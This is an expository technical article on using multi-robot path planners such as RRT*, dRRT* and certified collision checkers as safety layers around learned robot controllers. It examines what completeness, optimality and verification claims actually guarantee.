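# Multi-robot path planners as safety layers around learned robot controllers

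## The planner, the learned controller and the safety layer between them

A motion planner is a program that takes a description of a robot and its surroundings and searches for a collision-free path from a start to a goal. Many newer robots instead use a learned controller, a policy trained from data or by trial and error that maps observations to actions. Such a policy can learn skills that nobody has managed to write rules for, but its training does not guarantee that it will avoid collisions. One common remedy is a safety layer, a component between the policy and the motors that accepts, changes or replaces each proposed action before the robot carries it out. A multi-robot planner seems like a good candidate for this layer because much of its work is checking whether robots would collide with obstacles or one another. Its suitability depends on what engineers use it to do in the layer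 and what they mean when they call the result verified.

### Two robots in a corridor

Suppose two disc-shaped robots, A and B, each half a metre across, are in a corridor 10 m long and barely wider than they are. They can only roll forwards and backwards, so the position of a robot's centre along the corridor determines where every part of it is. This single number is the robot's configuration. A robot that drives about a room needs three numbers (two for position, one for heading), and an arm needs one for each joint. The free space is the set of configurations in which the robot touches nothing. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an easy way to find it for a disc, which is to grow the obstacles by the disc's radius and treat the robot as a point. The centre of A can therefore lie anywhere between the 0.25 m and 9.75 m marks.

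For two robots in the corridor, the composite space is a square in which each point is a pair of positions (x_A, x_B). LaValle (2020), in *7.2.1 Problem Formulation*, part of an online textbook, defines the composite space in general as the product of all the robots' configuration spaces, so its dimension is the sum of theirs. Points where a robot touches an obstacle or another robot are forbidden. In the corridor, the robots touch wherever x_A and x_B differ by half a metre or less, which makes a forbidden strip along the diagonal of the square. If A starts at the 1 m mark and B at the 9 m mark, swapping places means getting from the point (1, 9) to the point (9, 1), and no path exists because the strip separates them.

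If a bay just big enough for one robot is cut into the wall at the 5 m mark, each robot's position takes two numbers and the composite space has four dimensions. A path now exists: A waits, B pulls into the bay, A passes, and B drives on. *Fibration Trees* (Orthey, Pokorny and Kavraki, 2026) describes the usual ways to avoid a full search of the composite space. A prioritised planner plans for one robot first and treats its path as a constraint on the next. A decomposition-based planner plans for each robot alone and then tries to combine the results. Prioritised planning can easily fail in this corridor. If both robots have the same top speed and the planner sends the first one straight to its goal at that speed, the other cannot reach the bay in time, whichever robot is planned first. A search of the whole composite space can find the path on which one robot waits, but the difficulty grows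 exponentially with the number of dimensions, and *Fibration Trees* considers teams with up to 96 dimensions.

The planner finds forbidden regions by calling a collision checker rather than mapping them in advance. The checker is a routine that takes a configuration and returns whether the robot touches an obstacle, itself or another robot. *Multi-Robot Motions in Milliseconds* (Motes, Morales and Amato, 2026) explains that a team's configuration fails the test if any one of its robots does. The number of robot–obstacle tests grows in proportion to the number of robots, but every pair of robots also needs a test, and a team of ten has 45 pairs. To check a motion, the usual routine divides it into intermediate configurations, one for each time step, and tests each of them. Time matters because A and B can both drive over the 5 m mark without colliding if they do so at different times.

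A sampling-based planner uses such tests to map the free space. In the rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT), as Gammelli and colleagues describe it, the planner draws a random configuration, finds the nearest one already in its tree, and tries a short step from there towards the random one. If the collision checker passes this step, the planner adds it to the tree as an edge, a short motion joining two configurations. It repeats this until a branch comes close enough to the goal, then traces the path back to the start, or stops when its budget of samples runs out. RRT* also rewires the tree as it grows, so that the path keeps improving. McMahon, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on the Integration of Machine Learning with Sampling-based Motion Planning*, point out that these planners cannot confirm that no solution exists. In the corridor without a bay, an RRT would use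 up its sample budget and report the same failure as when a path exists but its random samples have missed it.

### What a learned controller puts out

Learned controllers differ in what they output. The simplest output one action at a time, such as a small displacement of the gripper or an acceleration. Many vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motion, instead output a chunk, which is a short sequence of actions. In the scheme described in *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), the robot executes the first few actions of a chunk, and the model then predicts a new one from the latest observation. Other policies rank a fixed set of actions. *GAMBIT* (Jain, Moldagalieva and colleagues, 2026) trains a network that gives each robot in a team a probability for every acceleration on a list, and a separate procedure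 picks from the list. A ranking provides an alternative when the first choice would cause a crash, which a single action does not. Chunks require a decision about how long a safety check remains valid. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot systems, describes chunks with a "validity lease", after which the system withholds them unless it has checked them again.

Training alone does not guarantee that a learned controller is safe. Imitation learning, in which a policy copies recorded demonstrations, reproduces the recorded behaviour but enforces no constraints when the robot runs. Huang and colleagues conclude that even a policy that matches its data well cannot guarantee safe execution. In reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error from rewards, the designer can penalise collisions, but *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues,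 2022) lists several ways this can fail. The designer may overlook some detail in the reward, so that the policy learns unsafe behaviour that scores well. Even if the reward is right, the robot may meet a situation unlike those in training. A policy can also learn to move safely but fail to do its task. All of these problems arise because a penalty discourages collisions without removing the colliding action from the set of actions the policy can output.

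### The safety layer as a function

Formally, a safety layer is a function φ that takes the current state x and the proposed action u and returns the action the robot executes, φ(x, u). If the proposed action is acceptable, φ(x, u) = u.

The state in this definition includes velocity as well as configuration. If B stands still in the corridor and A approaches at 1 m/s from 20 cm away, with brakes that can slow it by at most 1 m/s², A needs v²/2a, or half a metre, to stop. The collision checker finds no contact because A's configuration is still free, but a crash is already certain. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) makes the same point with a drone that flies towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The paper therefore reserves the term "safe set" for states from which the robot can avoid failure at all future times, which is a smaller set than the states in which it has not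 failed yet.

A layer needs some test of whether an action keeps the robot inside that set. Krasowski and colleagues write it as a function of state and action that returns 1 if it has verified the pair as safe and 0 otherwise. The function may reject a harmless action but must never accept an unsafe one. They then sort layers by what happens to rejected actions. Action replacement swaps the rejected action for a known safe one, while action projection looks for the safe action closest to the one proposed. Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses, so it suits controllers that rank actions.

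This arrangement is appealing because the policy can change without anyone having to redo the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation (2026)* aims to attach the safety case to the gate and not to whatever generates the actions. It adds that a natural and widely used way of certifying such gates breaks the conditions on which this separation depends. Its list of unverified generators includes sampling-based optimizers as well as learned policies. Randomised search can either propose motions or check them, and if it proposes motions that something else checks, nobody has to trust the search.

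### Three jobs for a planner

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides the safety layer, which it calls a safety filter, into a monitor that checks the proposed action, a fallback policy that keeps the system safe, and an intervention scheme that overrides the action if it fails the check. This division helps separate three jobs that people tend to lump together when they propose to "put a planner around" a learned controller.

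A planner can check a proposed action without searching, using only its collision checker and a model of what the action will do. The check must finish within one control cycle.

A planner can also supply the backup trajectory, a stored motion, usually braking to a stop, that is known to be collision-free from the robot's next state. The trajectory must start at the speed the robot will have in that state. An ordinary RRT path doesn't meet this requirement because it is a sequence of configurations without speeds. The planner must also find the trajectory before the robot executes the action being backed up. If the search fails, the safety layer rejects the action and uses the trajectory stored one step earlier, so unlucky sampling causes a needless stop.

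The most ambitious job for a safety layer is to take over and drive to the goal. In the Simplex architecture, which comes from the older tradition of runtime assurance, a verified baseline controller takes over when the high-performance one threatens safety, as *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving (2026)* describes it. But a baseline controller that only parks the car has not finished the task. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees (2026)* requires a fallback policy that itself reaches the goal, so that the wrapped system inherits this property. A planner could be that fallback in the corridor, where two robots that have braked nose to nose will stay there until something works out which of them should back up.

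Some designs treat braking and replanning as separate steps. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots (2026)* specifies four responses for when a robot has no admissible action left, each used only if the previous one fails: execute a certified braking manoeuvre, reverse to the last state that had admissible actions, replan, and call a human operator. Braking comes first, presumably because it is the only response that the designers can work out in advance. The paper also calls for developers to report how often each response is used, because a system that is safe only because it keeps stopping is useless.

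### Four claims that sound alike

When someone says that a planner makes a team of robots safe, they may be asserting any of the following:

1. The planner finds a path to the goal.
2. The path is free of collision in the model, along its whole length.
3. Every action the robots execute leaves them a safe continuation.
4. The real robots do what the model predicts.

None of these implies the next. A planner can find a path on which the robots clip each other between two of the moments that the collision checker tested. A path that is collision-free in the model doesn't guarantee that the learned controller's next action is safe, because the controller may not follow the path. The safe continuation may depend on a stopping distance of 50 cm, which increases to 70 cm on a wet floor.

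The converse also fails, because robots can have a safe continuation at every step even if no planner has found them a path to their goals. Two robots that stand still forever meet this requirement, and Hsu and his co-authors note that a robot that never moves stays collision-free. Accurate tracking does not guarantee safety either, since a robot that closely follows a colliding path will still collide.

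An engineer may call a system verified after establishing only one of four things: a theorem about the search, a proof about one path, a proof about the layer's rule for accepting actions, or measurements on the hardware. Even a proof about the layer's rule holds only under certain conditions. Krasowski and colleagues require a conformant model, one whose predictions cover everything the real system might do, and say that provably safe methods do not apply without one. *Physical AI* lists further requirements, including fresh state estimates with justified error bounds and a fallback in case the layer's own computation fails. Hsu and co-authors read every guarantee as applying only within an operational design domain, the set of conditions under which the designers expect the machine to work.

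### Why the kind of evidence matters

The claims are of different types, so they need different evidence, and more of one kind does not make up for the lack of another. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams (2016)* explains that formal verification can cover every state of a model, simulation only samples those states, and physical experiments are the most realistic but also the fewest, because they take time, money and care for the people involved. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots (2016)* instead distinguishes tests, which run a real robot in a real environment, from simulation and formal verification, which both depend on a model of the hardware and physics. An error in how the brakes are modelled can therefore affect both a million simulated runs and a machine-checked proof.

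A theorem about whether a planner finds a path covers every problem that meets its assumptions, including untried ones, but it cannot show that a particular path is safe. A proof about an individual path can show this, but only within the model. Proofs about the rule for accepting actions concern the safe continuation, also only within the model. Experiments with robot teams and arms test all the parts together and can expose failures that no one thought to model, but they cannot establish that failures never happen. After 1,000 independent trials without a collision, a true collision rate of about three in a thousand is still consistent with the results at the usual 95% confidence. Measurements of tracking error, the distance between a robot's planned and actual positions, directly test whether the machine follows the model, but only for that machine, at those speeds and on that floor. Reports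 from deployed robots cover conditions that no laboratory arranged, but they are the hardest evidence to interpret because a collision report seldom identifies which part of the system failed, and the number of near misses usually goes unrecorded.

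## What the theorems about sampling-based planners promise

People who propose RRT* for a safety layer often cite two theorems about it. One concerns finding a path (probabilistic completeness) and the other concerns finding a short one (asymptotic optimality). Both depend on conditions that are easy to overlook, and both describe what happens as the number of samples grows without limit.

### How RRT* grows its tree

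Solovey, Janson and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Asymptotic Optimality of RRT*, write the algorithm out line by line. Each round begins as in plain RRT: the planner draws a random sample, finds the nearest tree node, steers from it towards the sample by at most a fixed step length η, and has the collision checker test the edge. If the edge passes, RRT* adds two steps:

1. It chooses a parent. Among all tree nodes within a connection radius r of the new node, it picks the one that gives the cheapest collision-free route from the start.
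2. It rewires. If any of those neighbours would be cheaper to reach through the new node, and the line between them is free, the planner replaces the neighbour's old edge.

Plain RRT skips both steps and connects the new node to the nearest one. Suppose the nearest node is 0.3 m away and 5.0 m from the start along the tree, so RRT reaches the new node by a 5.3 m route. If another node is 0.6 m away but only 4.2 m from the start, RRT* connects to that one instead and gets a 4.8 m route. It then reroutes a neighbour 0.4 m from the new node through the new node, which shortens the neighbour's route from 5.6 m to 5.2 m.

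Given the same random samples, RRT and RRT* produce the same nodes and differ only in their edges. The extra steps in RRT* therefore improve the routes to places that RRT would also have reached, and RRT* inherits its completeness from RRT.

### Finding a path, given enough samples

A planner is probabilistically complete if the chance that it misses an existing path falls to zero as it draws more samples. The path must have clearance, meaning that every configuration within some distance δ > 0 of it is also free. *Does RRT* Work on Uneven Terrain Meshes?* (2026) restates the result that, without clearance, ordinary random sampling succeeds with probability zero. In the example of the two robots in the corridor, if the bay is exactly as wide as robot B, then B can enter it only along one line, and a random sample has zero probability of landing on that line. So suppose instead that the corridor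 and the bay leave a robot 1 cm to spare on either side.

Researchers argued for about two decades over the conditions under which RRT is complete, and in 2014 Kunz and Stilman showed that one variant from the original RRT paper is not. *Probabilistic completeness of RRT for geometric and kinodynamic planning with forward propagation* (Kleinbort, Solovey and colleagues, 2018) then gave a proof that, for a robot that can move in straight lines through its configuration space, assumes only that some path to the goal has clearance from obstacles. The proof places a chain of balls along that path, each with a radius of one fifth of the clearance, or of the step length η if that is shorter. If the tree has a node in one ball and the next sample lands in the following ball, the edge to that sample stays inside the clear region around the path, so the checker passes it. Each sample has the same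 probability of landing in the right ball, equal to the ball's share of the volume of the whole space. The planner needs at most one such success per ball, so the probability that it has not reached the goal after k samples is at most a·e^(−bk), where a and b are positive constants.

An engineer would have trouble using an exponential bound to set a time limit, because a and b depend on the length and clearance of a path that nobody has found yet.

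Even when both are known, the bound has little practical use. In the corridor, the two robots drive about 17 m in total and the clearance is 1 cm, so the proof needs 8,500 balls with a radius of 2 mm in a four-dimensional space. If the planner draws each robot's position from a box of 10 m by 1 m, a sample lands in the next ball with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻¹³. Getting through the whole chain would take about 10¹⁶ samples on average, or more than 300 years at a million samples a second. A real planner should need far fewer, because the proof counts only samples that land in the next ball and others can help too, but the theorem gives no estimate of how many fewer.

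This is why an RRT timing out in the corridor without a bay does not prove that no path exists. Exact algorithms can prove it, but only for simple cases. *Near-Optimal Min-Sum Motion Planning for Two Square Robots in a Polygonal Environment* (Agarwal, Halperin and colleagues, 2023) cites an algorithm that decides whether a path exists for two square robots sliding about a floor plan, in time that grows with the square of the number of corners. If two robots under a safety layer have braked nose to nose and RRT* keeps timing out, the operator cannot tell whether to give it another minute or move a robot by hand.

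### Finding the shortest path, and a gap in the proof

A planner is asymptotically optimal if the cost of its best path converges to the lowest possible cost as the number of samples tends to infinity. Karaman and Frazzoli (2011), in *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning*, proved that RRT lacks this property and designed RRT* to have it. Both planners take time proportional to n log n for n samples. The lowest possible cost here is the robust optimum, which is the lowest cost that paths with some clearance from obstacles can approach. When cost is path length, the optimal path often touches an obstacle and so has no clearance itself.

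The result depends on the connection radius. If the radius is too large, every new node requires many collision checks, and if it shrinks too fast, the tree misses shortcuts. Karaman and Frazzoli set it to r(n) = γ (log n / n)^(1/d), where d is the number of dimensions. The constant γ must exceed (2(1 + 1/d))^(1/d) · (μ/ζ)^(1/d), where μ is the volume of the free space and ζ is the volume of a ball of radius 1.

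Eight years later Solovey and colleagues found a gap in the proof, which also uses a chain of balls, this time along a nearly optimal path. Each edge in the tree runs from parent to child, so the proof requires a sample in the first ball, then a later one in the second, and so on to the goal. Karaman and Frazzoli had shown only that each pair of neighbouring balls contains samples in the right order. Suppose that sample 10 lands in ball 1, samples 3 and 11 in ball 2, and sample 4 in ball 3. Balls 1 and 2 contain samples in the right order (10, then 11), and so do balls 2 and 3 (3, then 4). But no sequence runs through all three balls in order, because ball 3 has no sample later than 11.

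The gap corresponds to a case that can arise in a real search. In Solovey and colleagues' counterexample, the tree first reaches the goal by a long detour, then grows along the good route from the goal towards the start. When this branch gets close to the start, rewiring fixes only the edges around the newest sample and leaves the rest pointing the wrong way. They also noticed that the original proof treats the nodes as evenly distributed, although steering moves any sample that lies far from the tree.

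Their corrected proof treats time as an extra dimension. They divide the later samples into consecutive time windows, one for each ball, and show that every ball very probably receives a sample in its window. This requires larger balls and therefore a larger radius, γ′ (log n / n)^(1/(d+1)). For any ε between 0 and 1 and a large enough γ′, the probability that the path costs at most (1 + ε) times the robust optimum tends to one as n grows.

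The larger radius gives the planner more neighbours to check. With 10,000 samples in two dimensions, and ignoring constants, the radius is about three times the old one and takes in about ten times as many neighbours. The constant γ′ also depends on the optimal cost, which is unknown. *Sampling-Based Motion Planning with Discrete Configuration-Space Symmetries* (2025) instead uses the length of a path found by plain RRT, which is an upper bound on the optimal cost.

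Solovey and colleagues left open whether the old radius is enough, but thought its success in practice was some evidence that it is. *Does RRT\* Work on Uneven Terrain Meshes?* (November 2026) still describes the algorithm with the old radius. *Bidirectional Sampling Based Search Without Two Point Boundary Value Solution* (2020) notes that the original proof of completeness remains valid, so the error affected only claims about path quality. At worst, a robot whose designers relied on the flawed proof would have taken a longer route than they expected.

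Even a correct proof of convergence may not establish how fast a planner converges. According to the survey *Asymptotically Optimal Sampling-Based Motion Planning Methods* (2020), plain RRT* provably converges more slowly than linearly, so the remaining excess cost does not shrink by a constant factor with each iteration.

### Neither theorem makes a returned path safe

Both theorems are about finding paths. Their proofs assume that returned paths are collision-free, because they assume a collision checker that accepts an edge only if the whole edge lies in free space. If a bug made the checker accept every edge, RRT would reach the goal sooner by passing through obstacles, and the probability that it returns some path would still tend to one. Ordinary checkers are more reliable than that, but they can miss a collision between two test points, and sampling more configurations does not correct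 this. It may even make the problem worse, since each extra edge is another one that the checker could wrongly accept.

Optimality can also make a path less safe. The shortest path around a corner touches the corner, so the longer RRT* runs when minimizing path length, the closer it tends to bring the robot to obstacles. An engineer who wants a safety margin has to add it separately, for instance by setting the robot's width in the collision checker to 5 cm more than its actual width.

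The theorems assume one start, one goal and one fixed free space. A planner in a safety layer gets a new problem whenever a robot moves in a way the plan did not foresee, and it may have a tenth of a second to solve it. The guarantees concern the limit of infinitely many samples, so they do not cover any of these searches. The basic theorems also assume that a robot can follow any straight line through its configuration space. Kleinbort and colleagues extend completeness to robots with momentum, provided that small changes in state and control have proportionately small effects, but the returned path still depends on a correct motion model.

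### Planning for the whole team at once

Coupled planning treats the team as a single robot with many parts and searches the composite space. RRT* works there unchanged, and its theorems hold with d equal to the total number of dimensions. Each edge moves all the robots at once, so the collision checker has to check every robot against the obstacles and every pair of robots against each other along the edge.

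This takes a lot of computation and memory because there are so many joint configurations. A roadmap is a graph of sampled configurations joined by collision-free edges. Suppose a roadmap of 1,000 nodes is enough to cover the free space of each of four robot arms. The four separate roadmaps have 4,000 nodes in total, but a roadmap of their composite space has 1,000⁴, or 10¹², and each motion through it requires collision checks on six pairs of arms. *dRRT* (Shome, Solovey and colleagues, 2019) plans for four arms with seven joints each, so a joint configuration consists of 28 numbers. At eight bytes a number, the nodes alone would fill 224 terabytes. Asymptotic optimality also requires the number of stored edges per node to grow with log n, where n is the number of nodes.

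A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this difficulty in general. Agarwal and colleagues cite a proof that planning for a team of square robots among polygonal obstacles is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. They also give the first polynomial-time algorithm that finds a nearly shortest joint path for two such robots. Nobody knows whether the exact shortest joint path for two squares can be found in polynomial time.

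### Searching the joint roadmap without building it

The main way to keep the guarantee of coupled planning without storing terabytes of data is the tensor roadmap. The planner first builds a separate roadmap for each robot, ignoring the others. A node of the tensor roadmap combines one node from each robot's roadmap, and an edge moves the robots simultaneously along edges of their own roadmaps. The planner computes each joint node from the individual roadmaps only when the search reaches it, so it never has to store the whole graph.

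Visiting a single node can still take a lot of computation. If each of the four arms has ten neighbouring nodes to move to, the joint node has 10,000 neighbours, and a standard graph search such as A* would have to look at all of them. Solovey, Salzman and Halperin (2013), in *Finding a needle in an exponential haystack*, avoid this with an algorithm called discrete RRT, or dRRT. It draws a random joint configuration and finds the nearest joint node in its tree, as RRT does. Then, for each robot separately, it picks the neighbour whose direction is closest to the direction of the sample, which takes 40 comparisons instead of 10,000. These neighbours together form the next joint node. The separate roadmaps already exclude obstacles, so the planner only has to check whether the robots hit one another on the way.

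In tests with up to ten robots and 60 dimensions, dRRT was at least ten times as fast as the alternatives its inventors knew of. They also proved that it will, with high probability, eventually visit every node of a connected graph. This guarantee covers only the positions in the graph, not every position in the room, so if B's roadmap has no node in the bay, dRRT can search forever without finding a way for A to pass.

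The original dRRT does not guarantee path quality. In *Scalable Asymptotically-Optimal Multi-Robot Motion Planning*, Dobson, Solovey and colleagues (2017) extended it to dRRT* by adding the parent choice and rewiring of RRT*, along with joint moves in which some robots stand still. They showed that the tensor roadmap comes to contain a nearly optimal joint path if each robot's own roadmap has a radius slightly larger than 2 (1/d)^(1/d) (log n / n)^(1/d). Here d is the dimension of one robot, so each arm's roadmap must be dense enough for seven dimensions rather than 28. The gap in the RRT* proof does not arise for these roadmaps, because their edges run in both directions and the order of the samples doesn't matter. Shome and colleagues extended the analysis and ran the planner's paths on real arms.

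### A guarantee for a finite number of samples

These results all describe a limit, but *Near-Optimal Multi-Robot Motion Planning with Finite Sampling* (Dayan, Solovey and colleagues, 2022) gives a guarantee for a finite set of samples. The user chooses a clearance δ and a stretch ε, and the theorem specifies the sample points and a connection radius of δ(ε + 1)/(ε + 2) for each robot's roadmap. If any solution with clearance δ exists, the resulting tensor roadmap is certain to contain a collision-free joint path whose cost is at most (1 + ε) times that of the best such solution.

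The points form a staggered grid rather than a random sample. The grid combines two square grids, with the points of one at the centres of the other's cells, so that no place is far from a sample. To prove the theorem, Dayan and colleagues start from the best joint path with clearance δ and choose grid points near each robot's part of it. They sort the arrivals at these points by time and move one robot at a time in that order. Each robot stays within δ/2 of where the best path would put it at that moment, and that path keeps the robots at least δ apart, so they cannot collide.

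The assumptions are strict. The robots are identical and can move in any direction at any time, a single central planner knows where all of them are, and the search must find the best path in the tensor roadmap. Because dRRT* searches at random, it reaches the guaranteed cost only in the limit, even on these roadmaps. Each robot also needs a large number of samples, as the table shows for a clearance of a tenth of the width of its configuration space.

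| Dimensions of one robot | To find any path | Within 2 times the best cost | Within 1.25 times the best cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 181 | 1,201 | 10,500 |
| 3 | 2,331 | 56,800 | 1.43 million |
| 4 | 49,300 | 2.83 million | 221 million |
| 6 | 18.9 million | 11.8 billion | 7.82 trillion |

For a seven-joint arm, the same formula gives about 440 million points to find any path at all, and each additional arm multiplies the size of the tensor roadmap by another 440 million. The theorem is therefore usable for a few robots on a floor but not for teams of arms.

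For robots on a floor, a grid search can show that no path with a given clearance exists, which RRT* cannot do. A grid with two points per square centimetre is enough to find a path whenever one with 1 cm of clearance exists. In the corridor, about 4,000 of these points lie in each robot's free space, so the two robots have 16 million joint nodes, and a computer can search them all. If it finds no route, then no path with 1 cm of clearance exists, provided that the edge checks are correct. An operator waiting beside two stuck robots would then know that more planning time won't help unless the robots can manage with a smaller clearance.

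Dayan and colleagues tested the grid in simulation with two, four and seven disc-shaped robots. With ε set to 50, the theorem permits a path 51 times as long as the best, but the paths found were at most 7.5% longer. In a scene with a spiral wall, the planner always succeeded with the grid but often failed with the same number of random points. In both two-robot scenes, some paths were shorter than the best path with clearance δ because the robots cut corners close to the walls or each other. The theorem assumes that a path with clearance δ exists, but it doesn't require the returned path to keep that clearance. The tests were limited to small teams because the search algorithms couldn't handle the larger roadmaps.

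### Planning for one robot at a time

Most planners for larger teams give up part of the guarantee for speed. Prioritised planning handles one robot at a time and treats the robots already planned for as moving obstacles. Each search covers only one robot's configuration space plus time, so the work does not explode with the size of the team. *SI-RRT and ST-RRT\* For Prioritized Multi-Manipulator Planning* (2025) compares two single-robot planners within this scheme, on teams of two to eight arms. SI-RRT first works out the time intervals in which each configuration is safe, while ST-RRT\* samples time as an extra dimension. On a benchmark of pick-and-place tasks, SI-RRT was faster, succeeded more often and found shorter trajectories. On random test problems, it also found shorter paths but took longer than ST-RRT\* to plan for six to eight arms.

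Prioritised planning is incomplete, as the corridor showed, because the planner never goes back to change the first robot's path. It also doesn't guarantee asymptotic optimality for the team, even when it is built on ST-RRT*, which is asymptotically optimal for a single robot (*AO-ARC*, 2026). Neither limitation makes a returned path more dangerous, because the planner has still checked every pair of robots. In a safety layer, an incomplete planner causes more needless stops and more calls to a human operator.

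Conflict-based search also plans for each robot alone but can revise its choices. As *Repulsive Trajectory Modification and Conflict Resolution for Efficient Multi-Manipulator Motion Planning* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the planner first finds the best trajectory for each robot separately and looks for conflicts. If arms 1 and 2 collide at some moment, it splits the problem into two versions. Each version forbids one of the arms from being in the configuration in which it collides at that moment. The planner replans for the restricted arm in each version, looks for conflicts again, and continues with the most promising version.

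This works well when few robots get in each other's way, but it would struggle in the corridor. Both robots start by driving straight at each other, and forbidding A its position at the moment of impact just makes A arrive slightly later, which delays the collision. The search may have to go through many such delays before either robot tries the bay. Hong and colleagues explain that arms with fixed bases and overlapping reach have a similar problem, because a trajectory that avoids one arm often hits another, and the number of versions can grow exponentially with the number of conflicts. Their method pushes the replanned trajectory away from all the other arms at once. In simulations with four, six and eight arms, this reduced the number of versions and raised the success rate. They also ran the method on physical robots.

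Conflict-based search has no useful limit on running time, and its guarantees depend on how the individual trajectories are planned. If it searches fixed roadmaps, it can be optimal for those roadmaps, and Dayan and colleagues' theorem gives the density they need for that optimality to be meaningful in the real space. If a randomized planner supplies the trajectories instead, each restriction rules out only a single configuration in a continuous space, so the next trajectory can pass a millimetre to the side and collide again.

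Several planners from 2026 try to recover the coupled guarantee with less computation. *AO-ARC* plans for the robots separately, repairs each conflict as a small joint problem, and enlarges that problem in time, space and number of robots whenever the repair fails. It therefore couples the robots only where they need it, though in the limit the joint problem can grow into the full composite problem. *Asymptotically Optimal Multi-Robot Task and Motion Planning* extends optimality to jobs that alternate between moving and handling objects. Its proof needs an extra condition, because a handover between two arms constrains different dimensions from a grasp by one arm, and the planner must keep sampling every kind of transition.

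*MR. POP* (2026) reports that dRRT still does not scale to large teams of arms and that the repeated searches needed for optimality are too slow for real-time use. Its planner runs a version of dRRT in parallel on a graphics processor and can pass the resulting path to an optimiser for smoothing. Starting from this path raised the optimiser's success rate on multi-robot tasks from 4% to 72%.

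## Proving that a planned path touches nothing

The theorems about RRT* assume that the collision checker never accepts a colliding edge. Most checkers do not meet this assumption because they test only individual configurations along the edge.

### How a sampled check passes a collision

Suppose the tip of an arm moves 1 m in a straight line, and the planner tests 100 configurations spaced evenly between the two ends. The tests are about 9.9 mm apart. If a steel plate 5 mm thick stands across the line, a needle-thin tip can cross it between two tests. If the plate's position is random, the check misses it about half the time.

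Tests are less likely to miss a collision when the parts are thicker, but they can still miss one. A round gripper 5 cm wide that brushes past the end of a thin plate can overlap it by up to half a millimetre between two tests. With 30 tests instead of 100, the overlap could be almost 6 mm.

Planners usually set the spacing between collision tests in joint angles. *FLASH-CBF-RRT* (Amani, Mojtahedi and colleagues, 2026) tried RRT-Connect, a version of RRT that grows one tree from the start and another from the goal, on 689 planning problems for a single arm. The planner tested edges every 0.01 radians, so a part 1 m from the axis of a turning joint moved 1 cm between tests. One of the 689 paths collided. *Sampling-based Certified Planning with Graphs of Convex Sets* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) ran the same planner on two arms reaching into shelves, with tests 0.03 radians apart. The planner found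 a path for every task, but after smoothing, only 45% of the runs passed a check of the continuous motion. The failures were not all collisions, because the continuous check also rejects paths that come within about 2 mm of an obstacle. The two results still suggest that the error rate of sampled checking depends heavily on the spacing, the smoothing and how cramped the scene is.

An engineer who knows how far the robot can move between tests can make the sampled check sound simply by enlarging the robot's model. If no point on the robot moves more than 1 cm between tests, every point stays within 5 mm of a tested position, so enlarging the model by 5 mm on all sides is enough. It is harder to prove the 1 cm limit for every part of an arm whose joints all turn at once.

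### Steps that cannot jump over an obstacle

Adaptive checking uses a limit on how fast any point on the arm can move to choose the spacing between checks. It needs a collision checker that returns the clearance (the distance to the nearest obstacle), not just "free" or "colliding". Xie and Alanwar derive the limit from the arm's dimensions. When joint i turns at speed |q̇ᵢ|, it moves any point beyond it at no more than rᵢ|q̇ᵢ|, where rᵢ is the greatest distance of any such point from the joint's axis. Adding these limits for all the joints gives a speed that no point on the arm can exceed. For an arm that reaches 1 m from the shoulder and 0.5 m from the elbow, turning both joints by 0.1 radians moves the hand at most 15 cm. If the clearance is 16 cm, a single query is enough to prove the whole motion safe.

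For a longer motion, the checker moves the robot along the edge by as much as the clearance allows, measures the clearance again, and repeats. It therefore cannot step over the plate, however thin the plate is. Suppose the plate is 60 cm ahead of the tip and the speed limit is twice the tip's true speed. The first step is then 30 cm and the next 15 cm. After nine steps the tip is 1.2 mm from the plate, which is below the preset minimum clearance of, say, 2 mm, so the checker stops and rejects the edge.

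If L is the most that the clearance can fall per radian of joint motion, a clearance of φ at one configuration proves that every configuration within φ/L radians of it is collision-free. Xie and Alanwar's planner needs this check because it searches a library of regions that have only passed statistical sampling. They calculated L ≈ 3.4 for their two arms and rounded it up to 6. In half a million random probes, the clearance never fell faster than 1.01 per radian. Using 1.01 would have allowed steps six times as long between clearance queries, but the proof would then also have depended on sampling. Even with L = 6, certifying a path for 14 joints and 903 pairs of bodies took about 200 queries, or just under half a second.

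The same reasoning applies to robots that move at the same time, because the gap between them closes no faster than the sum of their speeds. At the start of the corridor example, A and B are 7.5 m apart. If each drives at no more than 1 m/s, one distance query is enough to prove that they cannot touch for the next 3.75 seconds.

The usual objection to such bounds is that they are too cautious, because they assume the arm is fully stretched and every joint is moving it towards the obstacle. Amani and colleagues tighten the bound by starting from each part's actual speed in the arm's current posture and adding a limit on how quickly that speed can grow. Their planner also bends its edges around obstacles with a control barrier function (the "CBF" in the title), which limits how fast the clearance may shrink. With fixed 1 ms steps, the planner needed a median of 1,119 clearance evaluations per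 problem. The simple bound cut this to 529 and the tighter one to 298.

The certified planner was also faster than the uncertified one, taking a median of 4.45 ms per problem against 17.00 ms for RRT-Connect. Part of this gain comes from bending around obstacles rather than from the bounds, since a version that stopped at obstacles took 12.24 ms and solved only 631 of the 689 problems. On a real mobile robot with 17 degrees of freedom, planning took 12.21 ms against 27.05 ms. These results weaken the speed argument for sampled checking, at least in scenes where only the robot moves, as the method assumes.

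### Checking the space the robot sweeps through

Another sound method is to compute the robot's swept volume, a shape that contains everything the robot passes through during a motion, and test it against the obstacles. *Solving quantified constraint satisfaction problems with applications to control* (2026) includes a small example of this kind of computation. A three-link arm moves along a set path, and the program has to find every point in a 5-by-5 square that the hand never comes within 0.5 units of. The program divides the square into boxes and tries to decide whether each one stays clear for the entire motion. After 5.3 seconds, 9.2% of the square was still undecided, and after 291 seconds on a finer setting, 0.8% was. A planner would have to treat the undecided boxes as dangerous, so stopping early would leave it less free space to use without making the path less safe.

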